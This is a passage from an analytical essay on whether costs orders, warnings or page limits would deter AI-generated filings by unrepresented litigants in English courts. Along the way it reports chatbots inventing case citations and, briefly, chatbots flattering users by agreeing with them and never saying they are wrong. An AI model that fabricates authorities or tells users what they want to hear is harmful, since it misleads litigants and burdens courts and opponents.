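The model leaves out a lot, including court fees. If the claimant pays a £1,000 fee and recovers it only by winning, the break-even chance of winning rises from 37.5% to 39% for the free AI user, and from 5% to 9% for the claimant who could pay only £1,000 in costs. The fee affects the poorer claimant proportionately more because the court collects it in advance.

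Fixed costs have a bigger effect. They would normally apply to a £20,000 claim, and in the lowest complexity band a claimant who loses at trial would owe £6,091 rather than £12,000. For someone using free AI, the break-even chance of winning is then 23%. If the claimant were certain that the judge would find their conduct unreasonable and add 50% to the costs, the break-even chance would rise to 31%.

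The model also assumes that people are indifferent to risk, but few are when the sum is large compared with their savings. In the 1981 paper, Shavell expected risk aversion to discourage claims most under loser-pays, because the gap between winning and losing is widest there. In the example with free AI, the gap is £32,000 under loser-pays and £20,000 if each side pays its own costs. Shavell illustrated risk aversion by measuring satisfaction as the square root of wealth, so that each extra pound matters less. On that measure, a claimant with £30,000 would need about a 44% chance of winning to risk £12,000, instead of 37.5%.

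### Claimants with little to lose

The 5% figure in the table is an example of what economists call the judgment-proof problem. People treat a liability larger than their total assets as though it were equal to those assets. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 has no more reason to be careful than if the liability were $30,000.

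A litigant's limited ability to pay affects how much they file as well as whether they sue. Someone who can pay only £1,000 and loses a case that cost the opponent £12,000 will lose £1,000. If they had filed another 300 pages and raised the opponent's bill to £14,200, they would still lose £1,000. The ordinary loser-pays rule therefore gives them no financial reason to file less.

Orders for unreasonable conduct may deter people with limited assets a little better than loser-pays does. Shavell compared strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, with negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. He found that people with limited assets take more care under negligence, because proper care lets them escape liability. Loser-pays resembles strict liability, since even a well-behaved loser has to pay, while an order for unreasonable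 conduct is closer to negligence, since a litigant can avoid it by filing ten sensible pages.

So conduct orders might influence some people of modest means whom the loser-pays rule would not, provided they know what counts as reasonable.

Neither kind of order should worry someone with no money. England has no count of how many litigants in person have none. Most self-represented plaintiffs in Cohen-Sasson's American study had no fee waiver, so they probably had something to lose. Demanding money from litigants in advance would avoid having to collect it later. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warned that requiring people to show assets before they can take part in an activity can wrongly exclude those who have few.

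### Would documents get shorter?

Reading the 132,000-word skeleton argument in the Hancox appeal would take 8.8 hours at 250 words a minute, which would cost the other side £2,200 at £250 an hour. If the writer thinks there is a one-in-five chance of having to pay for this reading, and that the opponent would collect half the money, the expected charge is £220, a tenth of the other side's cost.

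A one-in-five chance of a costs order is probably an overestimate, because employment tribunals rarely award costs. But someone who files 300 pages must run a higher risk than average.

Spread over 300 pages, £220 is about 73p a page. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each page at £250 an hour would charge £125 a page. On these figures, the deterrent Buckland proposes is about 170 times weaker than the one he says AI has removed.

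A costs order can be a weaker deterrent than the old one, as long as the risk outweighs what the writer expects to gain from the extra pages. In a £20,000 case where each side pays its own costs, one extra percentage point of winning is worth £200 to the claimant. Claimants who think the 300 pages improve their chances by even two points should therefore file them and accept the risk. If they think the pages make no difference, they have a reason to cut them, and the chatbot that wrote the 300 pages can reduce them to ten in a minute or so.

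Apart from fixed costs, a costs order repays what the other side spent, so judges couldn't use a standard remedy for a rarely imposed penalty, which is to make it larger. At these odds, the order would have to be for £22,000 to make the writer expect a charge of £2,200, but a judge couldn't award that much if the other side had spent £2,200 on reading. Judges would have to make orders more often instead, and opponents would have to collect more of the money.

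In larger cases without fixed costs, the ordinary loser-pays rule discourages long filings more than a costs order for misconduct would, at least among people who can pay, because the opponent doesn't have to prove misconduct. A claimant with a 40% chance of winning has a 60% chance of paying for the opponent's time reading the filings, so the expected cost is £1,320 of the same £2,200.

Loser-pays can also make documents longer. In the 2003 work, Shavell argued that it encourages both sides to spend more on a case, partly because each has more to gain by winning. With £12,000 of costs at stake as well as the £20,000 award, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth about £320 instead of £200. The deterrent is still larger in this example, because the 300 pages would have to raise the chance of winning by about four points to be worth filing. But if a claimant can pay only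 £1,000 and already owes that much, more pages would not increase what they pay and might still help them win the £20,000.

### Florida's loser-pays rule

Making losers pay the winner's costs should reduce the number of claims and increase the share that are strong. In *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (1993), Polinsky and Rubinfeld showed this with two hypothetical claimants, one with a 30% chance of winning and the other with 80%. Each could win $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. If each side pays its own costs, both claimants sue.

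Now suppose the court raises the award to $174,000 and makes a losing claimant pay the defendant $46,000. These changes are just enough to make the weaker claim not worth bringing, and they make the stronger one more attractive. The average cost to the defendant stays the same, but spending on litigation halves because only one claimant sues.

In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's example, an ordinary loser-pays rule would not deter the weaker claimant, who still expects to gain $2,000. If AI did that claimant's work for free, the expected gain would rise to $16,000. They also set aside whether losers could afford the penalty, which is a large omission when the losers are litigants in person.

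Florida provides a rare test of the theory because, from 1980 to 1985, it applied a loser-pays rule to medical malpractice claims instead of the usual American rule that each side pays its own legal costs. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) compared Florida claims under the two rules. It found that under loser-pays, claimants won more often at trial, juries awarded more, and defendants paid more to settle out of court.

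Hughes and Snyder concluded that the claims people went on to settle or litigate under loser-pays must have been better on average, because settlements grew. If the rule had merely frightened people into accepting low offers, settlements should have shrunk. The result fits the theory well, since loser-pays gave people with poor claims more reason to drop them.

Other changes in medicine, insurance or the courts might also have contributed, because Florida introduced the rule for a period instead of assigning it to claims at random. Loser-pays may also have led claimants to spend more on their cases, as Shavell predicted, and better-prepared claims could have won more often even if they were no stronger to begin with. Hughes and Snyder considered the rule's effects on both the selection of cases and behaviour afterwards, and put more weight on selection.

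The evidence is less useful for Buckland's purposes than it appears. Most malpractice claimants presumably had lawyers, who knew about the costs rule and could estimate the chance of winning. A litigant in person may have only a chatbot for both. The study also measured the quality of claims, not the length of documents.

In addition, Florida was introducing loser-pays, while the High Court and much of the county court already have it. If the rule improves the mix of claims, those courts already benefit. The Florida result is more relevant to employment tribunals and small claims, but judges couldn't introduce a general loser-pays rule there by using their existing powers more often.

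### Sanctions and false citations in the United States

American judges have tried for over three years to deter one kind of AI misuse, the citation of cases that don't exist. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over fictitious cases that ChatGPT had produced. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. When he wrote that in May 2025, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

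The database covers court decisions worldwide about material that AI made up, mostly false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. A blog post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), recorded 1,545 on 4 June, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported 2,184 on 10 October. Of those 2,184, 1,492 (68%) were from the United States.

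| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Fines haven't stopped false citations. But a running total can only rise, so the rate of additions is better evidence of whether fines deter people. That rate roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 and then levelled off. If people used AI for more and more court documents over the summer, the share of those documents with detected false citations may even have fallen.

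Sanctions might have contributed to this, but so might better AI models and more careful checking by lawyers who had read about others being caught. Judges may also have stopped writing about every fake citation. The figures include decisions that Charlotin found long after they were issued, so small changes in the pace mean little. Nobody can say how many false citations there would have been without sanctions, because there is no comparable group of courts that never imposed them.

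In Britain, where few litigants in person have had to pay costs, the number of recorded cases involving false AI citations has recently grown faster. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and Lee had found 100 eight weeks later. That is about 13 new cases a month, compared with roughly four a month over the previous year and a half. Lenient judges could be the reason, which would support Buckland's argument, but Lee may be finding more cases because more people now know about his list.

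It is also hard to use penalties to deter mistakes that people don't know they are making. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish blog, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-generated answer. A prosecutor who does this risks their career. If that risk was not enough, a modest costs order is unlikely to make a layperson check more carefully.

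Length is different, because people can see that they are filing 300 pages. But American sanctions have mostly concerned invented law, and judges there have only recently begun to complain as loudly about volume. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reported that a Florida appeal court made that complaint in September 2026, a week before Buckland's speech. The court warned that both lawyers and litigants in person could use AI to produce "extensive and confounding documents". It also considered referring a lawyer for discipline, though she denied using AI to write court filings.

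### People whom the threat would miss

Many litigants in person don't know the costs rules when they start. Someone who has never heard of an order for unreasonable conduct won't be deterred by the risk of one, and making orders more often won't change this unless they hear about it. Lawyers read about sanctions in the legal press, but a tenant who sues once in a lifetime probably doesn't. A chatbot might mention the risk if the tenant asked.

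People also don't always find out whether their claim is any good before they file. The American law article *Modeling Frivolous Suits* treats suits by plaintiffs who could have investigated the merits but didn't as a large part of what people call frivolous litigation, separate from suits by plaintiffs who know that they should lose. AI has made filing much cheaper, so people have less need to look into a claim before deciding whether to file it.

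Costs rules are also less likely to deter claimants who overrate their chances, because people respond to the risk they think they face. A claimant with a 20% chance of winning who thinks it is 70% will sue under every rule in the first table, even if they have to pay a lawyer. If chatbots are as eager to please as Buckland thinks, and encourage people to believe they will win, they weaken the deterrent.

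Loser-pays can even make such disputes harder to settle. Suppose a claimant using free AI thinks a £20,000 claim has a 70% chance of success, while the defendant thinks it has a 30% chance and would spend £12,000 on a trial. If each side pays its own costs, the claimant will accept anything over £14,000. The defendant will pay up to £18,000 (£6,000 for the expected award plus £12,000 for the lawyers), so they can settle.

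Under loser-pays, the claimant's minimum falls to £10,400 because losing would be expensive. But the defendant now expects to get its costs back, so it will offer no more than £9,600. That is below the claimant's minimum, so the case goes to trial and the court has to read everything. Shavell showed that loser-pays generally makes trial more likely when the two sides disagree about who will win, although disliking risk makes them more willing to settle.

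Costs orders have even less influence before a claim begins. In *Justice in the machine age* (2026), the law firm Hogan Lovells expects AI to produce more complaints, threats and letters before action. It notes that the usual costs risk does little to discourage these, so the quality of the AI's work matters less. A company that spends £50 answering each of 1,000 such letters has spent £50,000. Unless the senders sue, there is no case in which a judge could order them to pay. The firm accepts that court fees and costs risks deter some low-value claims once people have to start proceedings.

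Finally, many of the claims that people file because of AI will be reasonable. In the worked example, free drafting lowers the break-even chance of winning from 55% to 37.5%, so the additional claims have a chance between those figures. If a hundred of them each had a 45% chance, about 45 would win. The hundred claims would take up a great deal of court time, but no judge could call it unreasonable to bring them.

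Buckland's proposal is aimed at people who conduct cases badly, but Briggs and Vos mostly predicted that AI would bring in more claims, many of them arguable. This is a serious gap in the argument for costs orders, because conduct orders would do nothing about a rise in arguable claims, even if judges used them perfectly. The ordinary loser-pays rule discourages some of those claims, but it already applies in most larger cases, and the 37.5% figure includes its effect.

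Judges could try to close the gap by penalising claims just because they are unlikely to succeed. Yablon (1996) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Frivolous Case* that any such rule must also deter some people who would have won, because nobody can know the result in advance. If a hundred claims each have a 20% chance of success, about 20 should succeed. Bebchuk and Chang (1996) similarly found in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that neither the English nor the American rule leads claimants to make the best decisions when they can't be sure of the outcome. Frivolous claims become a danger when litigation is cheap compared with the sum at stake, as AI has made it for many claimants.

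It also isn't clear that courts should want fewer arguable claims. Shavell points out that people may bring too many claims or too few, depending on which of two effects is larger. Claimants ignore the costs they impose on defendants and taxpayers, which leads to too many claims. They also ignore the benefit to everyone else when the prospect of being sued makes landlords, employers and drivers behave better, which leads to too few.

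### Would a warning work better than a penalty?

Buckland's opening warning would address some of these objections. People would learn about the risk while they could still shorten the document, and an order would be more likely if they ignored the warning. If a clear warning raised the chance of an order from one in five to four in five, the expected charge for the 132,000-word document would rise from £220 to £880, with no change in the amount of the order.

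There is little direct evidence that the risk of a costs order changes what people file, and the decided cases are mixed. In *Orton*, the bank's threats about costs did not persuade the claimant to give up, but the prospect of a barrister's fee did. A definite bill seems to have influenced him more than a possible one, which fits Buckland's account of why lawyers' fees used to limit litigation. But the threats came from his opponent, and he might have paid more attention to a judge.

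Two judges warned the claimant in *Thompson*, who was still ordered to pay large costs. Warnings sometimes fail, but published judgments can't show how often they work, because a judge has no reason to write about a litigant who reads a warning and files ten pages instead of a hundred.

In the United States, Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules lets judges penalise people for frivolous filings. Since 1993, a filer whose opponent asks for a penalty has normally had 21 days to avoid it by withdrawing the document. Kobayashi and Parker (2007) used a game-theory model to argue that the 1993 changes were likely to increase frivolous filing. This makes sense if filers lose nothing by trying and then withdrawing in time.

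The same could happen with AI slop if judges warned people only after receiving a bloated document. Every litigant would get one attempt without penalty, and an attempt takes almost no effort with a chatbot. By the time of the warning, the opponent's solicitor may already have spent 8.8 hours reading. Warning litigants before they file their first document avoids this, so Buckland has a good reason to want a warning at the start of a case.

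Florida also now requires the check before filing. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the state's amended court rules require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". If false citations in Florida fall compared with similar states over the next year or two, that will be useful evidence that people respond to a requirement imposed before they file. However, the rule covers only the accuracy of citations and does not limit the length of filings.

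## Is it fair to penalise people who cannot afford a lawyer?

It is fair to make litigants in person pay for ignoring a judge's clear instruction, provided they understood it and could have followed it. Charging them for an honest mistake, or for pages nobody had told them to cut, is much harder to justify. Buckland's distinction between uninformed and irresponsible use works fairly well for fake citations, but it gives judges little help with overlong documents and could lead them to punish someone who never understood the warning.

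### When a chatbot is the only help available

Briggs found in his 2016 review, well before people had chatbots, that fear of costs was keeping them out of court. More frequent costs orders would add to that fear, and would probably deter the wrong people. A cautious tenant with a good claim for a £1,500 deposit may abandon it after reading on a court form that using AI could lead to a costs order, while someone consumed by a feud ignores the warning and files another 50 pages.

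Supporters of costs orders can reply that Briggs was describing the ordinary loser-pays rule, whereas people can avoid an order for unreasonable conduct by behaving reasonably. That is a good answer for people who know what a court considers reasonable. But Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* cites a 2025 Administrative Justice Council report, which found that litigants with little legal experience generally find the system opaque, intimidating and complex. That makes them more likely to turn to a chatbot and less likely to realise that 80 pages is too many.

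Many people who cannot afford a lawyer have few alternatives to AI. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, told MPs that "supplementary services" had become a substitute for early advice funded by legal aid. Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI for Preparing Court* (2026) suggested that AI may be the first or only help that some court users get, and asked the Civil Justice Council not to discourage legitimate use. People who lost their legal aid, relied on free AI tools instead and were then ordered to pay costs for the AI's mistakes could reasonably feel cheated.

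Sir Colin Birss, who became master of the rolls on 1 November 2026, was fairly positive about litigants using chatbots. About a week after Buckland's speech, he told a conference of legal regulators that a real lawyer is far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots "would never see a real lawyer". *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports him saying that these people's documents often explain the case more clearly, and make more relevant points, than they could alone. If he is right, deterring people from using AI could leave judges with worse documents. Opponents also have to pay someone to read a rambling 30-page letter that a litigant wrote by hand.

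Pink Tape's *Wading through the Grey Goo* (2026), a post by a family barrister, warns that AI may create only an illusion of access to justice and leave litigants with worse results. She and Birss may disagree because they are thinking of different litigants, and nobody has measured which kind is more common.

Holli Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation suggests that many people don't know how to get good advice from a chatbot. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries from over 1,000 people to a legal tool running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 70% of the queries, the person gave no facts about their situation, which a solicitor would have asked for. Newer chatbots may be better at asking, but someone who doesn't know which facts matter will also struggle to notice when the answer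 doesn't fit their case.

A judge can make a solicitor who cites a fake case pay for it, but litigants who get one from a chatbot bear the consequences themselves. Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the courts service, criticised this gap in a report on family justice. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports her finding that people using tools such as ChatGPT face a risk "for which there is currently no redress", because regulation of legal services doesn't cover AI-assisted information before a case reaches court.

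Costs orders also hurt poorer people more. A £2,200 order takes 2% of the savings of someone with £110,000, but 73% of the savings of someone with £3,000. Employment tribunals can consider ability to pay, whereas the civil courts mostly look at what the other side reasonably spent.

### Can judges tell misuse from clumsy writing?

Alan Ma of Birmingham City University, who chairs the committee behind the Birmingham response, thinks judges are starting to discount submissions purely because they "look like" ChatGPT's work. He also thinks many litigants, especially those without lawyers, suffer for using AI honestly. His argument, summarised in New Law Journal's *AI in the dock*, draws on seven cases. He wants courts to introduce training, consistent guidance and standard ways of verifying AI output.

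One High Court case shows how this could happen. Mr Justice Kimblin noticed the unusual word "academicity", and the same formatting, in the papers of two litigants in person in the same week. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge raises concerns over litigants in person AI generated arguments* reports that he suspected AI and was sceptical about the submissions, but accepted that his concern "may be ill-founded". Lawyers occasionally use the word when they discuss whether a dispute still has any practical effect. A non-lawyer also appeared to be driving one of the claims behind the scenes, so the word may have come from him.

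Ma's claim about suspicion is stronger than his claim about penalties. Two of the cases he analysed, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, involved false citations, and courts have mostly let litigants in person off with a warning. The clearest exception is the couple in *Holloway*, who had to pay £750 after an honest mistake. But a judge who gives less weight to fluent prose without saying so leaves no record, so the harm Ma describes could be common even though nobody can count it.

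Judges could avoid most of this problem by not asking who wrote a document, since an irrelevant page is just as irrelevant if a person wrote it. Buckland's warning would make that harder because it mentions unreasonable expense caused by using AI, so an opponent who relied on it might have to prove that AI caused the expense. The Birmingham Law Society committee opposed making lawyers declare their use of AI in pleadings, partly because it expected the parties to argue about how much assistance counts. Litigants in person would face the same dispute and be less able to argue the point. Buckland could remove the reference to AI from the costs part of the warning and lose very little.

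### What the other side loses

The person on the other side may not be able to afford a lawyer either. Neither side has a lawyer in about one in six contested county court claims. An unrepresented opponent will find it just as hard to check a citation, and might give in because of a case that doesn't exist. So the difficulty laypeople have in checking cases is a reason to hold them responsible for what they file, as well as a reason to be lenient.

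*D (A Child) (Recusal)* shows how much trouble one long document can cause. A district judge had declined to find that a father had abused the mother. In January 2025 she asked the judge to withdraw from the case for bias, enclosing grounds that ran to 60 single-spaced pages, according to the family law blog Suesspicious Minds (2025). The judge withdrew without giving reasons or hearing from the father, and a second judge then set aside the first judge's findings. The father had to file appeals in three courts before the Court of Appeal reversed both decisions. He had three barristers there, while the mother represented herself.

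The judges caused much of this trouble, because they should have given the father a chance to respond. The Court of Appeal found no merit in the mother's allegation of bias, but it sent two of her other grounds back for another judge to decide. A large costs order at that stage might have punished someone who turned out to be partly right.

The mother had cited cases that did not exist, and did so again in her skeleton argument for the Court of Appeal. The court found that she had not intended to mislead, and called it "entirely understandable" that litigants in person should turn to AI for help. It also said that checking and correcting the errors takes time and money. In December 2025, nine months before the Employment Appeal Tribunal's similar ruling, it said that all parties, with or without lawyers, must ensure that the cases they cite are genuine and support their argument.

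Byrom fears that chatbots make family disputes worse by agreeing with whoever is using them. She thinks this could make litigants who are acting in good faith unwilling to compromise. Chatbots could also help domestic abusers produce convincing documents in bulk and use the courts as a weapon.

In *The Father v The Mother & Ors* (Lieven, 2025), a father without a lawyer tried to reopen findings that a judge had made in 2021, because a psychiatrist had since diagnosed him with autism. When she refused, he asked her to step aside and cited earlier cases about autism. She realised that many of the cases were not genuine and referred the matter to Mrs Justice Lieven in the High Court, who held two more hearings. His daughters were 14, 10 and 10, and the eldest asked the official representing them, "Can you ask the Judge to please make it stop".

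The mother applied for costs. Bains reports in *Judicial warnings against unverified AI use* that the judge ordered the father to pay, partly because of the fabricated cases and partly for his unfounded allegations. AI misuse thus contributed to another costs order against a litigant in person, although his wider conduct probably mattered more. The girls wanted the applications to end, which a costs order could not guarantee. The judge also extended an order that stops the father from applying again without permission until they turn 18.

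Family judges sometimes make one parent pay for tactics that increase the other's legal costs. The Association of Costs Lawyers' *Father who "prevented" mediation must pay mother's costs* describes a father whose urgent application stopped a mediation meeting and increased the mother's legal bill. But the bad behaviour has to be part of the litigation. New Law Journal's *Bad behaviour must relate to proceedings, holds Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court overturned a £385,000 costs order against a father in *Pringle v Nervo*. Sending the other parent a stream of AI-written applications would clearly be part of the litigation.

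Outside the family courts, the opponent may be a small employer or a landlord with one flat. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* describes lengthy, often meritless challenges that strain budgets and mix valid grievances with invented law. Two lawyers at the firm DWF wrote, in an article quoted by the Law Gazette, that fair treatment "does not require tolerance of abusive or meritless litigation", though they advised solicitors to write clearly to litigants in person and handle them carefully.

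Suppose a litigant files 20 AI-generated citations without checking them, and each takes five minutes to check. The opponent's solicitor then has to spend 100 minutes doing it, which costs about £417 at £250 an hour. If courts always excused citation errors because AI had made them, litigants would gain nothing by checking, and more of them would leave the work to the other side.

Long filings also harm people in other cases, who have to wait. A judge would need 8.8 hours to read Hancox's 132,000-word skeleton argument, enough time to read 88 statements of 1,500 words each. Pink Tape cites spring 2026 figures from Cafcass, which represents children in the family courts, showing a 15.9% rise in cases between private individuals such as separated parents. The barrister who writes Pink Tape suspects that AI was partly responsible, but admits that nobody collects the statistics that would show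 whether it was.

Costs orders would do the least for some of the people with the strongest complaints about AI slop. The money goes to the opponent, so it would not compensate other people waiting for their cases to be heard. An unrepresented opponent would also get little, because they have no solicitor's bill to recover and can claim only modest sums for their own time.

### Four litigants

A tenant might cite a case that a chatbot invented, believing it to be real. Critics of wider costs orders would have the judge disregard the case, explain the problem and move on. Buckland would also try to educate the tenant. A stricter supporter could point to the opponent's £417 and to *Holloway*, where the tribunal made a couple pay for the same mistake. Under existing judicial guidance, the judge should ask what checks the tenant made. The judge also needs to know whether anybody had explained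 how to check.

Buckland's opening warning makes this case harder. Once a court has told everyone to confirm that their authorities are real, a tenant who doesn't do so has disregarded an instruction. Hardly anyone would then count as uninformed, so the people Buckland wanted to educate would fall into the group he wanted to penalise with costs orders.

To preserve his distinction, judges should hold the warning against litigants only if those litigants could have acted on it. The warning could link to The National Archives' website and show people how to search for a case. The Law Society wants guidance that makes duties on AI clear to litigants in person as well as lawyers, according to Local Government Lawyer. Even good instructions wouldn't prevent every mistake. The mother in *D* cited a real House of Lords decision about the standard of proof to support an argument about "wilful evasion".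 She could have searched to confirm that the case existed, but she would have had to understand the judgment to discover the mistake.

An employee who repeats a false citation after learning that it is false is the easiest person to justify penalising, and many critics would probably accept a modest order. But they would ask who told her it was false. An employer's solicitor has an interest in telling her that a helpful case doesn't exist, and if she asks the chatbot, it may tell her that it does. Richard Dawson, who advises law firms, told the Law Gazette that a badly governed chatbot never tells users they are wrong. If the tribunal has told her that it can't find the case and asked her for a copy, she has no good reason to keep citing it.

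The judge should also find out whether she repeated the same false case or cited a new one. Citing a new one may mean she still doesn't know how to check citations, which was perhaps true of the mother in *D*. If the tribunal orders her to pay, the order should cover only the work she caused after the correction.

Buckland's distinction is least useful for a man in a boundary dispute who files 200 accurate but needless pages. The pages contain no errors to correct, and he may sincerely believe that every one helps. At two minutes a page, his neighbour's solicitor needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read them, which costs about £1,670. Supporters of costs orders would say that the neighbour shouldn't have to pay that bill just because the man was sincere. Critics would reply that a layperson who leaves out the wrong page can lose the case, so filing too much is the cautious choice.

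The judge would need to know roughly how many pages the dispute warranted, how many the solicitor had to read and, above all, whether anyone had told the man to file less. A general request to keep documents proportionate would not be enough.

Courts elsewhere have found it hard to write anything more precise about AI. Thomson Reuters' *Guiding self-represented litigants* reports that officials in Alaska tried to sort uses of AI into traffic-light categories, but struggled because the same use can be safe in one context and risky in another. A page limit is easier to understand. If a judge tells the man to cut his 200 pages to 20 and he files 180, it is fair to charge him for the reading. If nobody has told him, the judge should apply only the ordinary costs rules. Under those rules, the man would probably have to pay for much of it anyway if he lost a larger claim.

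A litigant might keep filing unsuitable documents because he can't understand the warning. Birss mentioned that AI can mask a litigant's lack of mental capacity. A confused letter might once have alerted court staff that its writer was struggling, but a chatbot can turn the same confused thoughts into tidy paragraphs, so on paper he looks like someone who understood the warning and defied it.

If the judge knew that a litigant lacked the capacity to conduct his case, few people on either side of the debate would want to penalise him. Critics would want the court to find him help before the case went any further. Supporters would probably agree, though they could fairly point out that his opponent has still paid to read his documents. Under Part 21 of the Civil Procedure Rules, someone who lacks this capacity must have a litigation friend, and steps taken before he has one have no effect unless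 the court orders otherwise, so a costs order against him might not stand.

A litigant may also fail to understand a warning for reasons unrelated to capacity. He may read little English, or have a learning disability and need a simpler explanation. The judge could then warn him again in words he can follow, and expect him to comply. A diagnosis does not excuse all behaviour. Lieven accepted that the father in her case was autistic, but thought that his behaviour affected other people in much the same way whatever its cause.

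National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, a Canadian opinion piece written from a judge's point of view, argues that judges must first learn to recognise litigants who cannot see the faults in what AI gives them. One way is to ask the litigant to explain the case aloud. The man in the boundary dispute could probably say why he wanted all 200 pages in front of the judge. Someone who can't explain what his own document means probably didn't understand the warning either. Judges can't do this if they decide costs on the papers alone, so they should speak to litigants in person before penalising them for ignoring a warning.

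## What else could courts do?

Courts have better ways than costs orders to keep documents short, such as page limits, which take effect before anybody has read the document and work even on people who have no money to pay a costs order. Judges can also strike out hopeless claims and restrain persistent litigants. But none of these measures does much about a large rise in arguable claims, which courts can handle only by getting through cases faster.

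### Page limits

The most promising proposal comes from Sir Colin Birss. In a speech defending litigants' use of chatbots, he suggested giving litigants in person perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits (supporting documents such as contracts, photographs and messages) as they wanted. Rose quotes him calling this an "incredibly simple" solution. The Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal and some business and property courts already have page limits, and Birss asked why the courts below them have none. "I propose to do it," he said. He became master of the rolls on 1 November 2026, but by early December he did not appear to have published a draft rule.

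Hancox's skeleton argument was 300 pages long, with about 440 words per page. Under a five-page limit, the other side's solicitor could have read it in just under nine minutes instead of nearly nine hours, at a cost of about £37 instead of £2,200. Nobody would have had to prove that Hancox behaved unreasonably or find out whether he could pay. A limit would work equally well on the small claims track, where judges can rarely award costs.

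A five-page limit would once have been harsh on people without lawyers, because writing briefly takes more skill than writing at length. A chatbot can now shorten a draft for them, but it may cut the wrong thing, and a tenant might not notice that an important date is missing. Judges would need to let people add a missing point later without penalty.

Litigants could also get round Birss's version of the limit. They could ask a chatbot for a 50-page "analysis" and attach it as an exhibit, unless the rule required exhibits to be evidence, not argument. They could also send several short documents. The 47 repetitive pages in the employment case described earlier came as four documents, so a limit should cover their total length.

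Some cases need more than five pages. A homeowner complaining of 40 defects in a builder's work would have an eighth of a page for each. Judges would therefore need the power to allow more pages, and some litigants would no doubt use chatbots to write long requests for them.

Courts would also have to decide what happens when someone ignores the limit. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's warning in Hancox's case suggests refusing the document. Court staff could do this without making a legal judgement, because they would only have to count pages or, preferably, words, since a smaller font fits more on a page. But refusal could be much too severe for someone who files a good claim on the last permitted day, because they would have no time left to file a shorter one. A safer rule would treat the claim as arriving on time, give the claimant 14 days to send a shorter version, and excuse the opponent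 from replying until then.

Birss could introduce a limit fairly quickly through a practice direction, which supplements the Civil Procedure Rules. Briggs explained in his May speech that a rule change requires a statutory instrument laid before Parliament, whereas judges can make and amend practice directions relatively simply. A practice direction for a pilot scheme can even override the rules. But Briggs also said that one pilot direction, for an electronic filing system, contained drafting errors that nobody fixed for almost ten years.

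Page limits would suit a one-year pilot. If half of the county court's hearing centres tried the limit, researchers could compare their reading time, hearing lengths and results with those of the other half. This would produce better evidence on page limits than anyone has on costs orders.

### Court fees

Lord Thomas's suggestion about fees was less definite. In the remarks Rogerson reported, he said only that courts should look at how they charge for access, without saying whether he wanted higher fees or a different kind. Participants in the same conference session discussed how AI has separated the cost of filing a claim from its merits. A higher fee would make filing expensive again but would do little to reconnect cost with merit, because people with strong and weak claims would pay the same amount upfront.

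Briggs said that courts "can't and shouldn't" use higher fees to hold back the claims he expects, and cited the *Unison* case. In that 2017 case, the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees of up to £1,200, which the government had introduced four years earlier, because they prevented people from enforcing their rights. Claims had fallen by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded had not risen, so the fees were a poor way of separating good claims from bad ones.

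Fees would also not affect many of the people Buckland had in mind. Courts waive them for people on low incomes, and defendants, who make up most litigants in person in the county court, pay nothing to file a defence.

Charging for long documents would be more precise than charging everyone more to sue. At £5 for each page after the tenth, a 300-page document would cost £1,450 to file. The page charge is far more than the 73p a page that a writer might expect to lose through a costs order, and the court would collect it in advance. But a rich company could simply pay, while a tenant who needed 20 pages would have to find £50. A page limit treats them alike and is easier to run.

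### Powers against bad claims

A judge can strike out a claim or defence, which ends it without a trial, if it has no reasonable grounds or abuses the court's process. A judge can also do this when someone breaks a rule or court order, and so could strike out the case of someone who kept ignoring a page limit. *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026), by the law firm DWF, advises organisations to assess claims early and consider applying for a strike-out. It also mentions summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because one side has no real prospect of success.

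Strike-out works against litigants without money, and it saves the cost of a trial. But the opponent must first read the claim and usually pay a lawyer to make the application, which may cost more than a small claim is worth. A judge cannot use strike-out to dispose of an arguable case buried in a hundred pages, but can strike out the document and let the litigant write another. The paperwork can also continue after a strike-out, as it did when Hancox produced his 300 pages while appealing against one.

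In an employment tribunal, a judge who thinks that an allegation or argument has "little reasonable prospect of success" can make a deposit order. The person making it must then pay up to £1,000 or lose the right to pursue it. The judge must look into what they can afford before setting the amount. If they pay and then lose for substantially the reasons the judge gave, the tribunal normally treats them as having behaved unreasonably, and the deposit goes to the other side.

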